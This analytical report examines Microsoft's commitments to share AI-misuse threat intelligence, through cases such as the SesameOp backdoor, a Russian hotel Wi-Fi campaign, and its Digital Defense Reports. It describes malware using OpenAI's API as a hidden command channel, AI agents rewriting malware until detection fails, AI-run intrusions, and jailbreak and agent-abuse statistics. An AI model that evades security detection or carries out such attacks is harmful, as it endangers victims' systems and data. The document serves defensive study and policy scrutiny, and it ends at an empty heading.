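# Microsoft's position on sharing AI misuse threat intelligence with industry and governments

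## The February 2024 principles on threat actors using AI

Microsoft sells cloud computing, AI models and security software, and its security staff often see hackers and criminals using AI, including other companies' AI. It says it will tell others about this misuse, on terms it largely sets itself. Microsoft made four commitments in its February 14, 2024 blog post *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*: to act against attackers who use its own AI services, to notify other AI companies whose services attackers use, to exchange information with "other stakeholders", and to inform the public. These voluntary commitments don't mention governments, although Microsoft does refer some cases to law enforcement, and they don't give any outside body a role in checking whether Microsoft follows them.

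Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking, how, and from which accounts or servers, gathered so that defenders can act on it. A threat actor is a person or group that carries out cyberattacks, fraud or covert influence campaigns. Security companies give code names to the threat actors they follow. Forest Blizzard, for example, is Microsoft's name for a Russian military intelligence group that overlaps with what other researchers call APT28 or Fancy Bear. The naming matters because attackers repeat themselves. A group that rents a server for one break-in may well use it for the next, and a defender who has already linked that server to the group will recognize the second attempt sooner.

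### How Microsoft can see misuse of another company's AI

In early 2024 Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 nation-state actors and 50 ransomware groups, which typically lock a victim's data and demand payment. This tracking drew on more than 65 trillion security signals a day from cloud services, customers' devices and the teams that respond to break-ins, according to Microsoft's bulletin *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI*, published the same day as the principles.

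Analysts and automated systems use this material to match up the accounts, servers and other traces that each actor leaves. If a server already tied to a known group starts exchanging traffic with an AI service, Microsoft passes that lead to the AI provider (a company that offers AI models or services to others). The provider then searches its own records for the account behind the traffic. Microsoft described roughly this sequence for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It collected activity from infrastructure that it knew attackers were using, then shared it so that OpenAI could look for abuse on its platform. Microsoft did not explain how it first picks out the AI-related activity.

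The two companies need each other's information because they see different things. Suppose a server linked to a North Korean group connects to a chatbot company's API, the interface through which a program uses an online service. Microsoft may know whose server it is and when it connected, but encryption will normally hide what the user typed. The chatbot company can read the prompts and close the account, but its staff may not be able to tell the account from any other paying customer's. The companies have to combine what they know to see that a particular spy agency is using a particular model.

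The method misses some attackers. It depends on attribution, which means identifying the group or state behind an attack, so it produces no leads on a group that nobody has identified. It also produces no leads on a known group that has moved to new servers. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on his own hardware sends no traffic to any AI provider, so Microsoft has no provider to notify.

### The four commitments

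Microsoft published the principles alongside findings it and OpenAI had made on five state-linked groups. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use...*, an Associated Press report, noted that every case involved models the two partners owned, and that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. The launch therefore showed that Microsoft could share leads with a close business partner. The second principle calls for sharing them with competitors, which is harder.

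| Principle | Trigger | What Microsoft undertakes | Who receives information | What Microsoft decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | An identified threat actor uses Microsoft's AI services, systems or APIs | To disrupt the activity, for example by disabling accounts, ending service or limiting access | No recipient named | Which response is "appropriate" |
| Notification | Microsoft detects a threat actor using another provider's AI | To notify the provider promptly and share relevant data | The provider, which can verify the finding and act under its own policies | How fast to notify, and with which data |
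| Collaboration | No single event; the exchange should happen "regularly" | To exchange information about threat actors' use of AI | "Other stakeholders" | Who they are, how often, and through what channel |
| Transparency | Microsoft has acted under the principles | To report its actions, including the misuse it found in its own systems | The public and stakeholders | What is "appropriate" to disclose, when and in what form |

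The principles apply once Microsoft judges that a user is a threat actor. The action principle covers an "identified" malicious actor, a class in which Microsoft includes three kinds of group. Advanced persistent threats are well-resourced hacking groups, usually working for states, that stay inside a victim's systems for long periods. Advanced persistent manipulators are their equivalent in influence campaigns. The third kind is the cybercrime syndicates that Microsoft tracks. This threshold is reasonable, because cutting off a customer or reporting one to another company on thin evidence could do real harm. But the commitment may not cover a newcomer with no history or a lone fraudster whom Microsoft has never profiled, though Microsoft remains free to act against them.

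The principles are also a little imprecise about whose AI they cover. Microsoft introduced them as a response to attackers' use of "our AI tools and APIs", but the notification principle covers only other companies' tools. Microsoft's bulletin of the same day omits the word "our". The notification principle is more specific than the introduction, so it presumably takes precedence, and Microsoft's later statements support that reading.

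### Promptly, relevant, appropriate

The notification principle is the most distinctive of the four, and what it requires depends largely on two undefined terms, "promptly" and "relevant data". "Promptly" could mean within an hour or within a month. An attacker can abandon an account in an afternoon, so a provider that is notified late may find only old logs instead of a live account. "Relevant data" could mean a single server address, which may not be enough for the provider to find anything, or a full file with times, malware samples and the reasoning behind the attribution.

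The principles set no rule for what Microsoft must share or when, so an outsider who learned that it had waited six weeks would have no standard for calling the delay a breach. A fixed deadline might push Microsoft to name a group before its analysts were sure, and a duty to share everything could expose customers' data or reveal how Microsoft watches the attackers. These seem to be good reasons for allowing exceptions to a rule, but they are weaker reasons for having no rule.

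The provider that receives a notice decides how to respond. Microsoft wrote that sharing the data lets the provider "independently verify" the finding and act under its own policies. This protects the provider's customers from a mistaken accusation, and Microsoft could hardly promise to close accounts on a system it does not control. But Microsoft can fulfill its promise even if the attacker's account stays open. Leaving the response to each provider also fits poorly with the collaboration principle, which aims for "collective, consistent, and effective" responses, because two providers with different policies can respond differently to the same evidence about the same group.

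Microsoft asked for nothing in return. Other providers don't have to acknowledge a notice, report what they did, or warn Microsoft when the same group turns up on Microsoft's services. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had together set out principles that would guide both companies, but the text commits only Microsoft. Microsoft's *Shaping Global Policy for a Secure Future*, an undated policy paper that appears to come from autumn 2025, further confuses the matter by saying that the company adopted its approach "in partnership with OpenAI".

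### Stakeholders and the public

The phrase "other stakeholders" is vague. It could cover rival AI companies, security researchers, customers, police forces and intelligence agencies, or only some of these. In the policy paper, Microsoft describes multistakeholder diplomacy as work that brings together governments, industry and civil society, which suggests that the phrase includes governments. The principle therefore very likely permits sharing with governments, but it does not require it.

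The most concrete collaboration in the 2024 post is with MITRE, a US nonprofit that maintains two public catalogs of attackers' methods, ATT&CK for cyberattacks in general and ATLAS for attacks involving AI systems. Microsoft proposed nine categories of AI-assisted technique for these catalogs, including using a language model to research targets, to find software vulnerabilities and to help malicious activity blend in with normal traffic. A common vocabulary lets defenders at different companies compare what they see. Descriptions of methods can go to everyone and stay useful for years. The leads covered by the notification principle, such as the address of a live server, are sensitive and go out of date quickly, so a company could share methods freely while sharing few leads.

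The transparency principle has a similar gap. Microsoft promised to inform the public about "actions taken" under the principles, which can naturally be read to include its notices to other providers. But the details it specified concern misuse detected within its own systems and the measures it took there. It did not promise to publish how many notices it sends, who receives them, or what results, and the phrase "as appropriate" qualifies the whole commitment. Microsoft needs some discretion because publishing too early can warn the attacker, but it also set no schedule or format. In practice, its annual Digital Defense Reports have become one of the main places to look for this information.

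Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the same information. In a post written during the RSAC security conference, Microsoft (2026) said that its ability to observe, act and "share intelligence at scale" sets it apart. This gives it a reason to share, since visible sharing advertises the product, but also a reason to hold some material back for paying customers. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) is a free article on how attackers use AI, but it ends by directing customers with a Defender security license to reports with more intelligence on the attackers' tactics. None of this breaches the principles, in which Microsoft never promised to give everyone the same information. Critics had raised a related complaint on the day of the launch. Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran, asked in Bajak's report why companies were not building more secure models "instead of selling defensive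 tools for a problem they are helping to create".

### Where the principles came from

Microsoft wrote that the principles build on its responsible AI practices, its code of conduct for customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and its voluntary commitments on AI. Microsoft and six other AI companies made those commitments at the White House in July 2023. One was to work toward sharing information, among companies and with governments, on matters such as dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

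The notification principle is a step forward from the 2023 promise, which described only a general direction, because it specifies when to notify and whom. The 2024 principles are a step back on governments, which they do not mention, although the White House text did.

The Bletchley Declaration, which Microsoft also cited, is less relevant. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 (Microsoft's post counts 29 countries). The declaration lists cybersecurity among the main concerns about the most capable AI models and encourages developers to be open about how they monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. It is a statement of shared concern among governments and does not require companies to notify competitors of anything. Microsoft said only that it wanted to advance the declaration's goals.

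### Restatements since 2024

Microsoft does not appear to have formally revised the principles. A March 2026 note on the original post only directs readers to a newer article, *AI as tradecraft*. There, Microsoft reports that it has disrupted thousands of accounts linked to fraudulent North Korean IT workers and has "partnered with industry and platform providers to mitigate misuse". It names OpenAI as a collaborator on one older case. It also describes North Korean operatives using an AI application called Faceswap to put their faces into stolen identity documents, but does not say whether it alerted anyone behind the application.

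Microsoft restated the pledge most clearly in its 2025 policy paper, writing that it "has committed to alerting other AI providers" when threat actors use their platforms, so the pledge was still company policy more than a year later. This shorter version is looser than the original. It omits "promptly" and "relevant data", and intelligence is now shared "through frameworks such as" the two MITRE catalogs. Microsoft still features the paper on its web page *Cybersecurity Policy and Diplomacy*, which lists countering the malicious use of AI first among the company's three aims for AI security.

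Two other Microsoft documents that might have included an update do not. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), first published in February 2025, covers the capabilities of Microsoft's most advanced models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a destructive cyberattack. It provides for reporting serious incidents to regulators and affected customers "as appropriate", but does not mention reporting them to other AI providers. The framework comes with internal audit, board oversight, a review at least every twelve months and a promise to publish material changes within 30 days, none of which Microsoft attached to the 2024 principles. The pages on AI misuse in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describe safeguards, research and a police operation against a fraud network, but do not mention the four commitments.

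The more substantial development has come through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit for developers of advanced AI. Its member firms, including Microsoft, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The agreement provides a standing channel with obligations on more than one company, which the 2024 principles lacked. Microsoft reports that members have used the channel but gives no cases or numbers.

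The agreement only partly overlaps with the notification principle. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, "threats" means attempts to gain unauthorized access to advanced models or to manipulate them, and members may share information about the actors responsible. A spy agency that opens an ordinary account and asks for help with a phishing email is doing neither, but Microsoft's own pledge would still cover that case. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing. It also said that voluntary exchanges with governments may stay informal, with the two sides agreeing on what is useful to share.

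## Notifying other AI companies: the SesameOp case

Microsoft's best-documented notice to another AI company concerns SesameOp, malware that its incident responders found in July 2025 while investigating an intrusion. The attackers, whose aim was apparently espionage, had kept their access for several months. SesameOp received commands through OpenAI's API. Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled an API key and its account. Microsoft described the malware publicly on November 3, 2025.

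### How the malware used OpenAI

SesameOp is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Regular connections to an unfamiliar server can expose a backdoor. SesameOp instead connected to OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom AI assistants. The attacker left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account. The malware collected them, ran them on the victim's computer and posted the encrypted results to the same account. No language model had to read or write the messages.

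Microsoft could examine the infected computers. Its analysts took the malware apart, learned what the traffic to OpenAI was for, and found an API key stored in the program. They could not look inside the account the key belonged to or close it. OpenAI could do both, but it probably had little reason to suspect this customer, who was making a small number of ordinary requests containing unreadable text. The text turned into commands only on the victim's computer, which OpenAI could not see.

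OpenAI's records may also have held a clue to other victims. The malware labeled its storage in the account with the infected computer's name, so a second infected computer would probably have left another label. Microsoft did not say whether OpenAI found one.

SesameOp slightly eases the worry that the February 2024 principles might cover only groups Microsoft already tracks. The lead came from a victim's computers rather than a known group's servers, and Microsoft named no group or state when it published the case.

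Disabling an API key stops only the account it belongs to, and the attacker can open another. Microsoft's public post helps because it includes a search that customers can run to see which programs on their computers contact OpenAI's API.

### Limits of the case

Microsoft did not give the date of its notice, so outsiders cannot check whether it was prompt. Microsoft published more than three months after the discovery, but that gap is weak evidence of when it gave notice, since companies often delay publication while they investigate. Microsoft also did not list what it shared.

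OpenAI was probably the easiest company for Microsoft to notify, because the two were already close business partners and their security teams had worked together before. OpenAI had closed the accounts of the five state-linked groups disclosed in February 2024 after exchanging information with Microsoft, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*. Notifying a company without such ties would be a harder test of Microsoft's position on sharing.

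SesameOp was also barely a case of AI misuse. The review found that the account had made a limited number of API calls and had used no other OpenAI models or services. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor*, an OpenAI spokesperson said there was no evidence that the attacker had used the company's models, and that "any web service could be abused in this way". This seems right, since attackers have long hidden commands in ordinary cloud storage and chat services. Security teams routinely report such abuse to whoever runs the service, so Microsoft might well have sent the same notice if it had never published the principles.

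### Anthropic and the hotel Wi-Fi campaign

A later case involved much heavier use of AI, but less is publicly known about who told whom. On July 31, 2026, Microsoft (2026) described CaptiveCrunch, its name for a Russian espionage campaign against hotel Wi-Fi networks. The attackers redirected travelers' traffic to steal their sign-ins and install malware. Microsoft tied them to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft wrote that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations, without naming the AI, and thanked "our partners at Anthropic and OpenAI" for their help with the investigation.

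Six weeks later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described what appears to be the same group using Claude. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It noted that Microsoft had already published a report on the hotel technique.

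The two accounts again show how differently the companies see the same attacker. Microsoft's analysts, who had the malware, noticed that the group was revising its tools quickly and that one program contained tidy comments explaining how to avoid particular Microsoft detections. They concluded that the author "might have leveraged" AI to write it. Anthropic could see that when a security product flagged a piece of the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it repeatedly until nothing detected it. An analyst who has only the malware sees the new versions but has to guess how they were made.

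Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic has said who contacted whom, or what they exchanged. Anthropic's report does not credit Microsoft with a tip about this group, although it credits the research project All Eyes on Wagner with one about a Russian influence operation. Anthropic also wrote that it shares intelligence with industry partners, so it could have alerted Microsoft first. The case is good evidence that Microsoft works with an AI company other than OpenAI, but weaker evidence that Microsoft notified that company of misuse.

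Anthropic is both a competitor and a partner of Microsoft, which announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $5 billion in the company. Microsoft therefore has, or has agreed to take, a financial stake in both of the AI companies it has thanked by name.

There appears to be no public record of a similar notice to Google, Meta, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face or any Chinese AI company. Microsoft may still have sent some, since such notices are normally private and it never promised to publish each one. A recipient could also have acknowledged one somewhere that attracted little attention.

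The closest case involving a Chinese AI company is in Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026), which covers scams that imitate ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Microsoft found a fake DeepSeek installer on GitHub, the code-hosting site it owns, and passed the details to GitHub, which took the page down. Microsoft did not mention telling DeepSeek. The notification principle did not require Microsoft to do so, because the criminals were using DeepSeek's name and not its AI.

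### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Case-by-case notices depend on someone at Microsoft knowing whom to call. Since March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement has given its members a formal, standing channel to one another. The members include Microsoft and its rivals Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The agreement took about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had already tried sharing information on a small scale, alerting researchers at other member companies to OpenAI's threat intelligence reports and to jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) that Anthropic had published.

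The agreement covers threats to the models themselves, vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. SesameOp doesn't fit well under any of these, since the attacker neither broke into a model nor manipulated one. The hotel campaign fits a little better because what Anthropic learned about Claude's usefulness to the hackers could count as a capability of concern, though a lead on one spy's account might not.

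The agreement also limits how recipients can use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For example, a member may use a rival's information to profile attackers or to test its own safeguards. The Forum calls the sharing itself voluntary and mentions no duty to report a particular case, so Microsoft's own pledge is stronger on this point.

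The Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that by February 2026 its members had exchanged material ranging from security vulnerabilities to collections of jailbreaks. In May it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no examples and did not say what each company had contributed, so Microsoft's part beyond signing the agreement is unknown. The Forum was still working to bring in other developers of advanced AI. In June its executive director told a congressional subcommittee that all six members were party to the agreement (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Hugging Face and the Chinese companies are not members.

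### Objections to sharing with rivals

A recipient may leak the information, deliberately or because a government requires it. Microsoft has faced this problem in the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's software so that they can prepare defenses. MAPP covers software flaws rather than AI misuse, but in both cases Microsoft must decide whom to trust.

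In July 2025 Microsoft cut back what it gives to MAPP members in countries that require companies to report software flaws to the government, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). China has required this within 48 hours since 2021, and at least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the program. The change followed attacks that used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to breach more than 400 government agencies and companies. Microsoft blamed Chinese state hackers and investigated whether a MAPP member had leaked the flaws. The cause remains unclear, and a company spokesman spoke only of "multiple working theories". Microsoft had already accused one Chinese member of a leak in 2012 and suspected at least two others in 2021.

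The affected companies no longer receive sample code that demonstrates a flaw. The spokesman said they would get a general written description when Microsoft released the fix. Microsoft now says in its program rules that they get general information six hours before the release. Other members receive fuller guidance, in some cases five days ahead.

MAPP therefore both illustrates the objection and answers it, because Microsoft adjusted what each member receives and kept the program going. Microsoft could do the same with AI notices, since the phrase "relevant data" lets it send less to a company it trusts less. A provider can often act on an API key and a few timestamps without learning how Microsoft found them. This answer is weakest when a Chinese state group is using a Chinese provider's model, since even a minimal notice could end up warning the attacker. The notification principle has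 no exception for this case, and Microsoft does not seem to have explained how it would handle it.

Unlike the AI principles, MAPP also requires members to sign a non-disclosure agreement and to report back 10 and 30 days after each monthly release, including on which flaws they built protections for.

Notifying another AI company can put customer privacy at risk, because evidence from a break-in can include the victim's data. A notice can also identify the wrong person. Anthropic found that attackers often use stolen API keys, so their activity appears under the key owner's name. One hacktivist ran a campaign this way for a month, and Storm-2139, a group that Microsoft took to court, used stolen keys for Microsoft's own AI service.

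Microsoft can address the first concern by sending only technical details, and it published the SesameOp case without naming the victim. The second concern is a reason for the provider to check before it acts, which the notification principle provides for. But it is weak grounds for staying silent, because the owner of a stolen key needs to know about the theft.

Competitors who exchange information privately risk violating antitrust law. The Forum says it built legal safeguards for this reason, and Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. The risk seems small for the kind of notice Microsoft sent to OpenAI, since an attacker's API key reveals nothing about prices or product plans. It is probably greater when Forum members discuss capabilities of concern, because details of what an unreleased model can do are commercially valuable.

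Notifying a competitor takes Microsoft's analysts time and helps the competitor protect its service. A provider that discloses misuse of its own service may also get bad press. After Anthropic published its September report, David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warned that some coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that Anthropic had uncovered the misuse itself. He expected companies to stop publishing such findings unless they had an incentive or obligation to continue (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

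Microsoft has a strong reason to keep sending notices because the victims are often its customers. SesameOp's operators hid their malware in Microsoft's programming tools, and the hotel campaign targeted Microsoft 365 accounts. Closing the attackers' accounts at OpenAI or Anthropic therefore protects Microsoft's business too. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on others, for instance when a propaganda group uses a rival's chatbot to write posts for another company's social network.

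## Public disclosure: the Digital Defense Reports of 2024 to 2026

Microsoft's notices to other AI companies are normally private, so outsiders depend largely on what it chooses to publish. Its main regular publication is the Digital Defense Report, which comes out each October and covers the year ending in June. Microsoft has released three editions since it published the transparency principle in February 2024. They describe attackers' use of AI in growing detail but do not appear to include the number of accounts Microsoft closed, notices it sent to other providers, or cases involving its own models.

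### What the reports rest on

In the latest edition, *Decoding emergence*, Microsoft (2026) reported that it processes more than 165 trillion security signals a day. A signal is a record of an event on a computer or online service, such as a sign-in or the opening of a file. The daily total was 78 trillion in the 2024 edition and more than 100 trillion in the 2025 edition (Microsoft, 2025).

These totals show how much Microsoft can see, but they are a poor guide to how much attackers are doing. Between the last two editions, the number of signals rose by about 65%, but the number of new malware files Microsoft blocked each day rose only from 4.5 million to 4.7 million, and its daily detections of identity risks fell from 38 million to 31 million.

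Signals are also of limited use for detecting AI, since phishing emails aren't labeled as written by a chatbot. The reports therefore also draw on investigations of break-ins, the work of Microsoft's Red Team (staff who attack systems to test them) and other organizations' research.

### How the three editions compare

| Edition | Signals a day | AI misuse disclosed | Sharing between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
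| 2024 | 78 trillion | Mainly AI-made images and audio in state-backed influence campaigns | A general call for industry and governments to cooperate |
| 2025 | Over 100 trillion | Phishing, deepfakes, malware and the search for software flaws; one case involving Microsoft's own AI service | Partnerships with "even competitors"; advice to exchange threat data in real time |
| 2026 | Over 165 trillion | AI agents that carry out parts of an attack, and occasionally most of it | A section on collective defense; the main takeaway on "shared threat intelligence" concerns a defender's own systems |

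Microsoft describes the 2024 edition as exploring generative AI's "growing impact on cybersecurity", but the impact was modest at that stage. Chinese groups favored AI-generated images and Russian groups favored audio, but Microsoft had not seen this material sway audiences.

The 2025 edition covered many more uses. It also came with one of the few counts of AI misuse that Microsoft has published. In July 2025, the company identified more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content, over twice as many as in July 2024. The count covers what Microsoft found online and doesn't show which models made the content or whether anyone told the models' providers.

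The 2025 edition is the most explicit of the three about sharing. Two Microsoft executives wrote in its introduction that companies must form partnerships "across industry peers and even competitors" against common adversaries. One of its ten recommendations was to exchange real-time threat data with peers, industry groups and government. Both passages are advice to other organizations' security leaders. Microsoft described its own commitment more vaguely, saying it was dedicated to working across sectors and borders to "share threat intelligence". *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), Microsoft's announcement of the edition, again called for collaboration across industries and governments but did not name anything the company would send to a competitor.

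One of the 2026 edition's ten takeaways is that "shared threat intelligence" is key to defense. Microsoft (2026) defines this as the degree to which "a defender's systems" share and correlate what they detect, though the phrase may sound like a call for companies to share with each other. Suppose an employee clicks a link in an email, someone then signs in to her account from a new country, and a server starts copying files. Three separate security tools may each treat their own event as minor, and only a system that combines the events will detect the break-in. This is sensible advice, but an organization could follow it without telling anyone else what it found.

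None of the ten takeaways in the 2026 edition repeats the 2025 advice to exchange threat data with peers, and none recommends sharing it with competitors. Microsoft still supports cooperation more broadly. The 2026 edition has a section called "Cybercrime disruption and collective defense", and one takeaway calls for sustained cooperation on cybersecurity policy.

### AI-run attacks in the 2026 edition

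Microsoft's main new finding on AI misuse is that attackers have begun to hand more of an attack over to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps. *The CISO Cheat Sheet to Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2026* (Microsoft, 2026), a staff member's post for chief information security officers, summarizes the evidence in three stages. AI helped orchestrate a real campaign between September and November 2025, models completed entire attacks in laboratories between April and June 2026, and autonomous attacks appeared in the real world in July 2026.

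In laboratory tests, two leading models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both completed a 32-step attack without human help on a simulated company network that nobody was defending. The UK AI Security Institute separately found that GPT-5.5 could complete the institute's own simulated network attack, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Models that anyone can download were about seven months behind closed ones at orchestrating attacks.

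Microsoft was more restrained about real attacks, reporting that the volume of AI-orchestrated activity was still low and that people still gave meaningful direction in most complex end-to-end intrusions. The report's introduction likewise describes agentic systems as only "beginning to automate more of the attack lifecycle". Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, also quoted the report's finding that AI had increased the speed and scale of attacks without adding new methods. According to Coker, attackers already inside a network could now find passwords, move between computers and steal data in minutes instead of days.

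Other companies disclosed the two best-known cases. Anthropic reported the 2025 espionage campaign, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organizations. Sysdig, a cloud security company, documented JadePuffer, the July 2026 case that Microsoft, in its summary, calls the first documented automated ransomware extortion attack. Microsoft added that it had seen AI-orchestrated intrusions with some of the same elements.

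Citing cases reported by others is fine, and it spreads the information to readers who follow only Microsoft. But it does little to satisfy the transparency principle, in which Microsoft promised to report what it found and did itself.

Microsoft's own data is stronger on attacks against AI systems. Four techniques made up roughly 90% of the attack activity it observed against AI workloads on Azure, its cloud platform:

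| Technique | Share | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious link injection | 52% | Gets harmful links into material that an AI system handles |
| Jailbreaks | 16% | Gets a model past its safeguards |
| Tool and agent abuse | 12% | Turns an AI system's tools, such as access to email, against its owner |
| Identity and credential abuse | 10% | Uses stolen or misused sign-in details |

Defenders can use these figures to decide where to look first, but they mostly cover attacks on AI systems and include much less on criminals who use AI as a tool. Jailbreaks overlap most with AI misuse, because a person who gets past a model's safeguards may want its help with a crime. The shares also don't show how many attacks there were, how many succeeded or how often Microsoft closed an attacker's account.

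### The posts between editions

An annual report comes out too rarely to keep up with this subject, and Microsoft's blog posts show how much its assessment changed during 2026. In March, Microsoft reported only early experiments with AI agents and said that unreliability and operational risk still limited their use. CyberScoop noted that generative AI, which writes text or code on request, still made up most of the activity, though Microsoft thought a shift to agents was underway. The March post was more cautious than the 2025 edition, whose introduction had described AI-powered agents as already "capable of adapting their tactics on the fly".

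In April, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) still described attacks as typically having a person in the loop. It claimed that 54% of recipients clicked on AI-assisted phishing emails, compared with about 12% for traditional ones. Microsoft called this a 450% increase, but the increase is 350%, since 54 is four and a half times 12.

The two percentages also match those in a 2024 experiment that Fred Heiding and colleagues ran with 101 participants. They probably come from that experiment rather than from Microsoft's observations of real attacks, although the post introduces them with "we are seeing". In the experiment, emails written by human experts did as well as the AI's, so the AI's advantage was in producing expert-quality messages cheaply, which is still a serious problem.

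Microsoft's October post, *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), gave much more specific evidence. Microsoft placed each of the most active North Korean groups on a four-stage scale: emerging, expanding, accelerating and operationalized. Three groups had reached the top stage, where AI is part of their whole workflow, and none remained at the bottom, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). Microsoft still judged that people were directing the operations.

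In one case, Microsoft's analysts found more than 100 PDF files that the group Onyx Sleet had made in August and September 2026 to lure specific targets. The files' metadata showed that the group had produced dozens at a time within minutes, so Microsoft concluded that an AI platform had very likely written them. Other defenders can apply the same test, but it does not identify the platform, so they cannot tell which provider to notify.

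Onyx Sleet is also one of two North Korean groups that have adopted ARTEX, a free tool that appeared on GitHub in July 2026 and uses AI agents to probe and break into networks. In early November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers using ARTEX to search GitHub for secret codes that let one application act inside another organization's systems. Agents then used the codes to take further actions there. A day later, Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reported that a profit-seeking group, Storm-3358, began using ARTEX against financial organizations in October.

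*Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft had named six groups that used ARTEX by the end of November, including the Chinese group Salt Typhoon. In some cases the groups had gained privileged access to a network within minutes. The disclosure was quick and useful, given that the next Digital Defense Report was not due for almost a year.

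ARTEX also shows why public posts matter when the notification principle cannot help. The tool has no model of its own, so each attacker connects it to one. If an attacker uses a downloaded model instead of a commercial one, Microsoft has no provider to notify and can only warn the likely victims.

### What the reports leave uncounted

The headline figures in the 2025 and 2026 editions don't include how many accounts Microsoft disabled because threat actors were using its AI, how many notices it sent, how many providers received them or how many acted. An outsider would need these totals to check whether Microsoft followed its February 2024 principles. The 2025 edition covers Storm-2139, the group that misused Microsoft's own AI service, but a single case doesn't show how common such misuse is. The "thousands of accounts" that Microsoft disrupted in its campaign against fraudulent North Korean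 IT workers comes closer to such a total, but Microsoft presented the number as a result of its work against fraud, not as a count of AI misuse.

Microsoft can count what it blocks. In a marketing sheet for the 2025 edition, Microsoft (2026) said it had stopped $4 billion in fraud in a year and was blocking 1.6 million attempts an hour to create fake accounts. It also regularly publishes the number of government demands it receives for customer data.

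A yearly total of notices that named no recipients would neither warn attackers nor embarrass providers. The total would be hard to interpret, since ten notices in a year could mean either that attackers rarely used other companies' AI or that Microsoft rarely looked for such use. Even so, it would show whether Microsoft uses the notification principle regularly, which the public cannot tell from SesameOp and a few acknowledgments.

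### Microsoft's commercial interest

Microsoft profits when organizations worry about cyberattacks, because many of them then buy security products. In the April post, it advertised its sharing at scale as part of "the differentiation that matters" and ended with a link to its security products. The 2026 edition's advice to connect signals across email, identity and cloud systems is sound, but it also describes what Microsoft's security suite does. The marketing sheet even repeats the 2025 line about working with competitors.

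The promotional material is sometimes more dramatic than the report. In the report's introduction, Microsoft wrote that AI had compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes". In a web summary released the same day, *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), Microsoft wrote that parts of the attack chain had shrunk "from days to seconds". The two phrases may refer to different steps, but a customer who reads only the summary will see only the more alarming one.

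Microsoft's data is also skewed toward its own customers. *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (Virtualization Review, 2025) explains that security companies often have large and useful datasets, but each dataset mostly covers what the company monitors, so a company that protects email will find that email is the main danger. Microsoft's finding that the United States suffers about a quarter of attacks must partly reflect where its customers are.

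Figures from different years are also hard to compare. Coker reported from the 2026 edition that the share of incidents that began with phishing had risen from 7% to 23%, while the share that began with other social engineering had fallen from 15% to 7%, and suggested that generative AI was partly responsible for the rise in phishing. The two 2025 figures add up to 22%, but the 2025 edition attributed 28% of the breaches investigated to phishing or social engineering. Microsoft may have changed its categories or used a different set of cases. The rise in phishing is therefore weak evidence about AI, because some of it could be a change in labeling.

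The reports still have value because few other companies can watch email, sign-ins and cloud servers on this scale, and Microsoft publishes them for free. Several of the findings also undercut a sales pitch based on fear of AI. Microsoft reported that AI-orchestrated attacks were still rare, and its Red Team wrote that most of the weaknesses it exploits in identity systems have "nothing to do with AI". A reader can reasonably trust Microsoft's descriptions of particular attacks, which other security companies can often check, more than its broad claims about how fast the danger is growing.

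### The Cyber Safety Review Board's criticism

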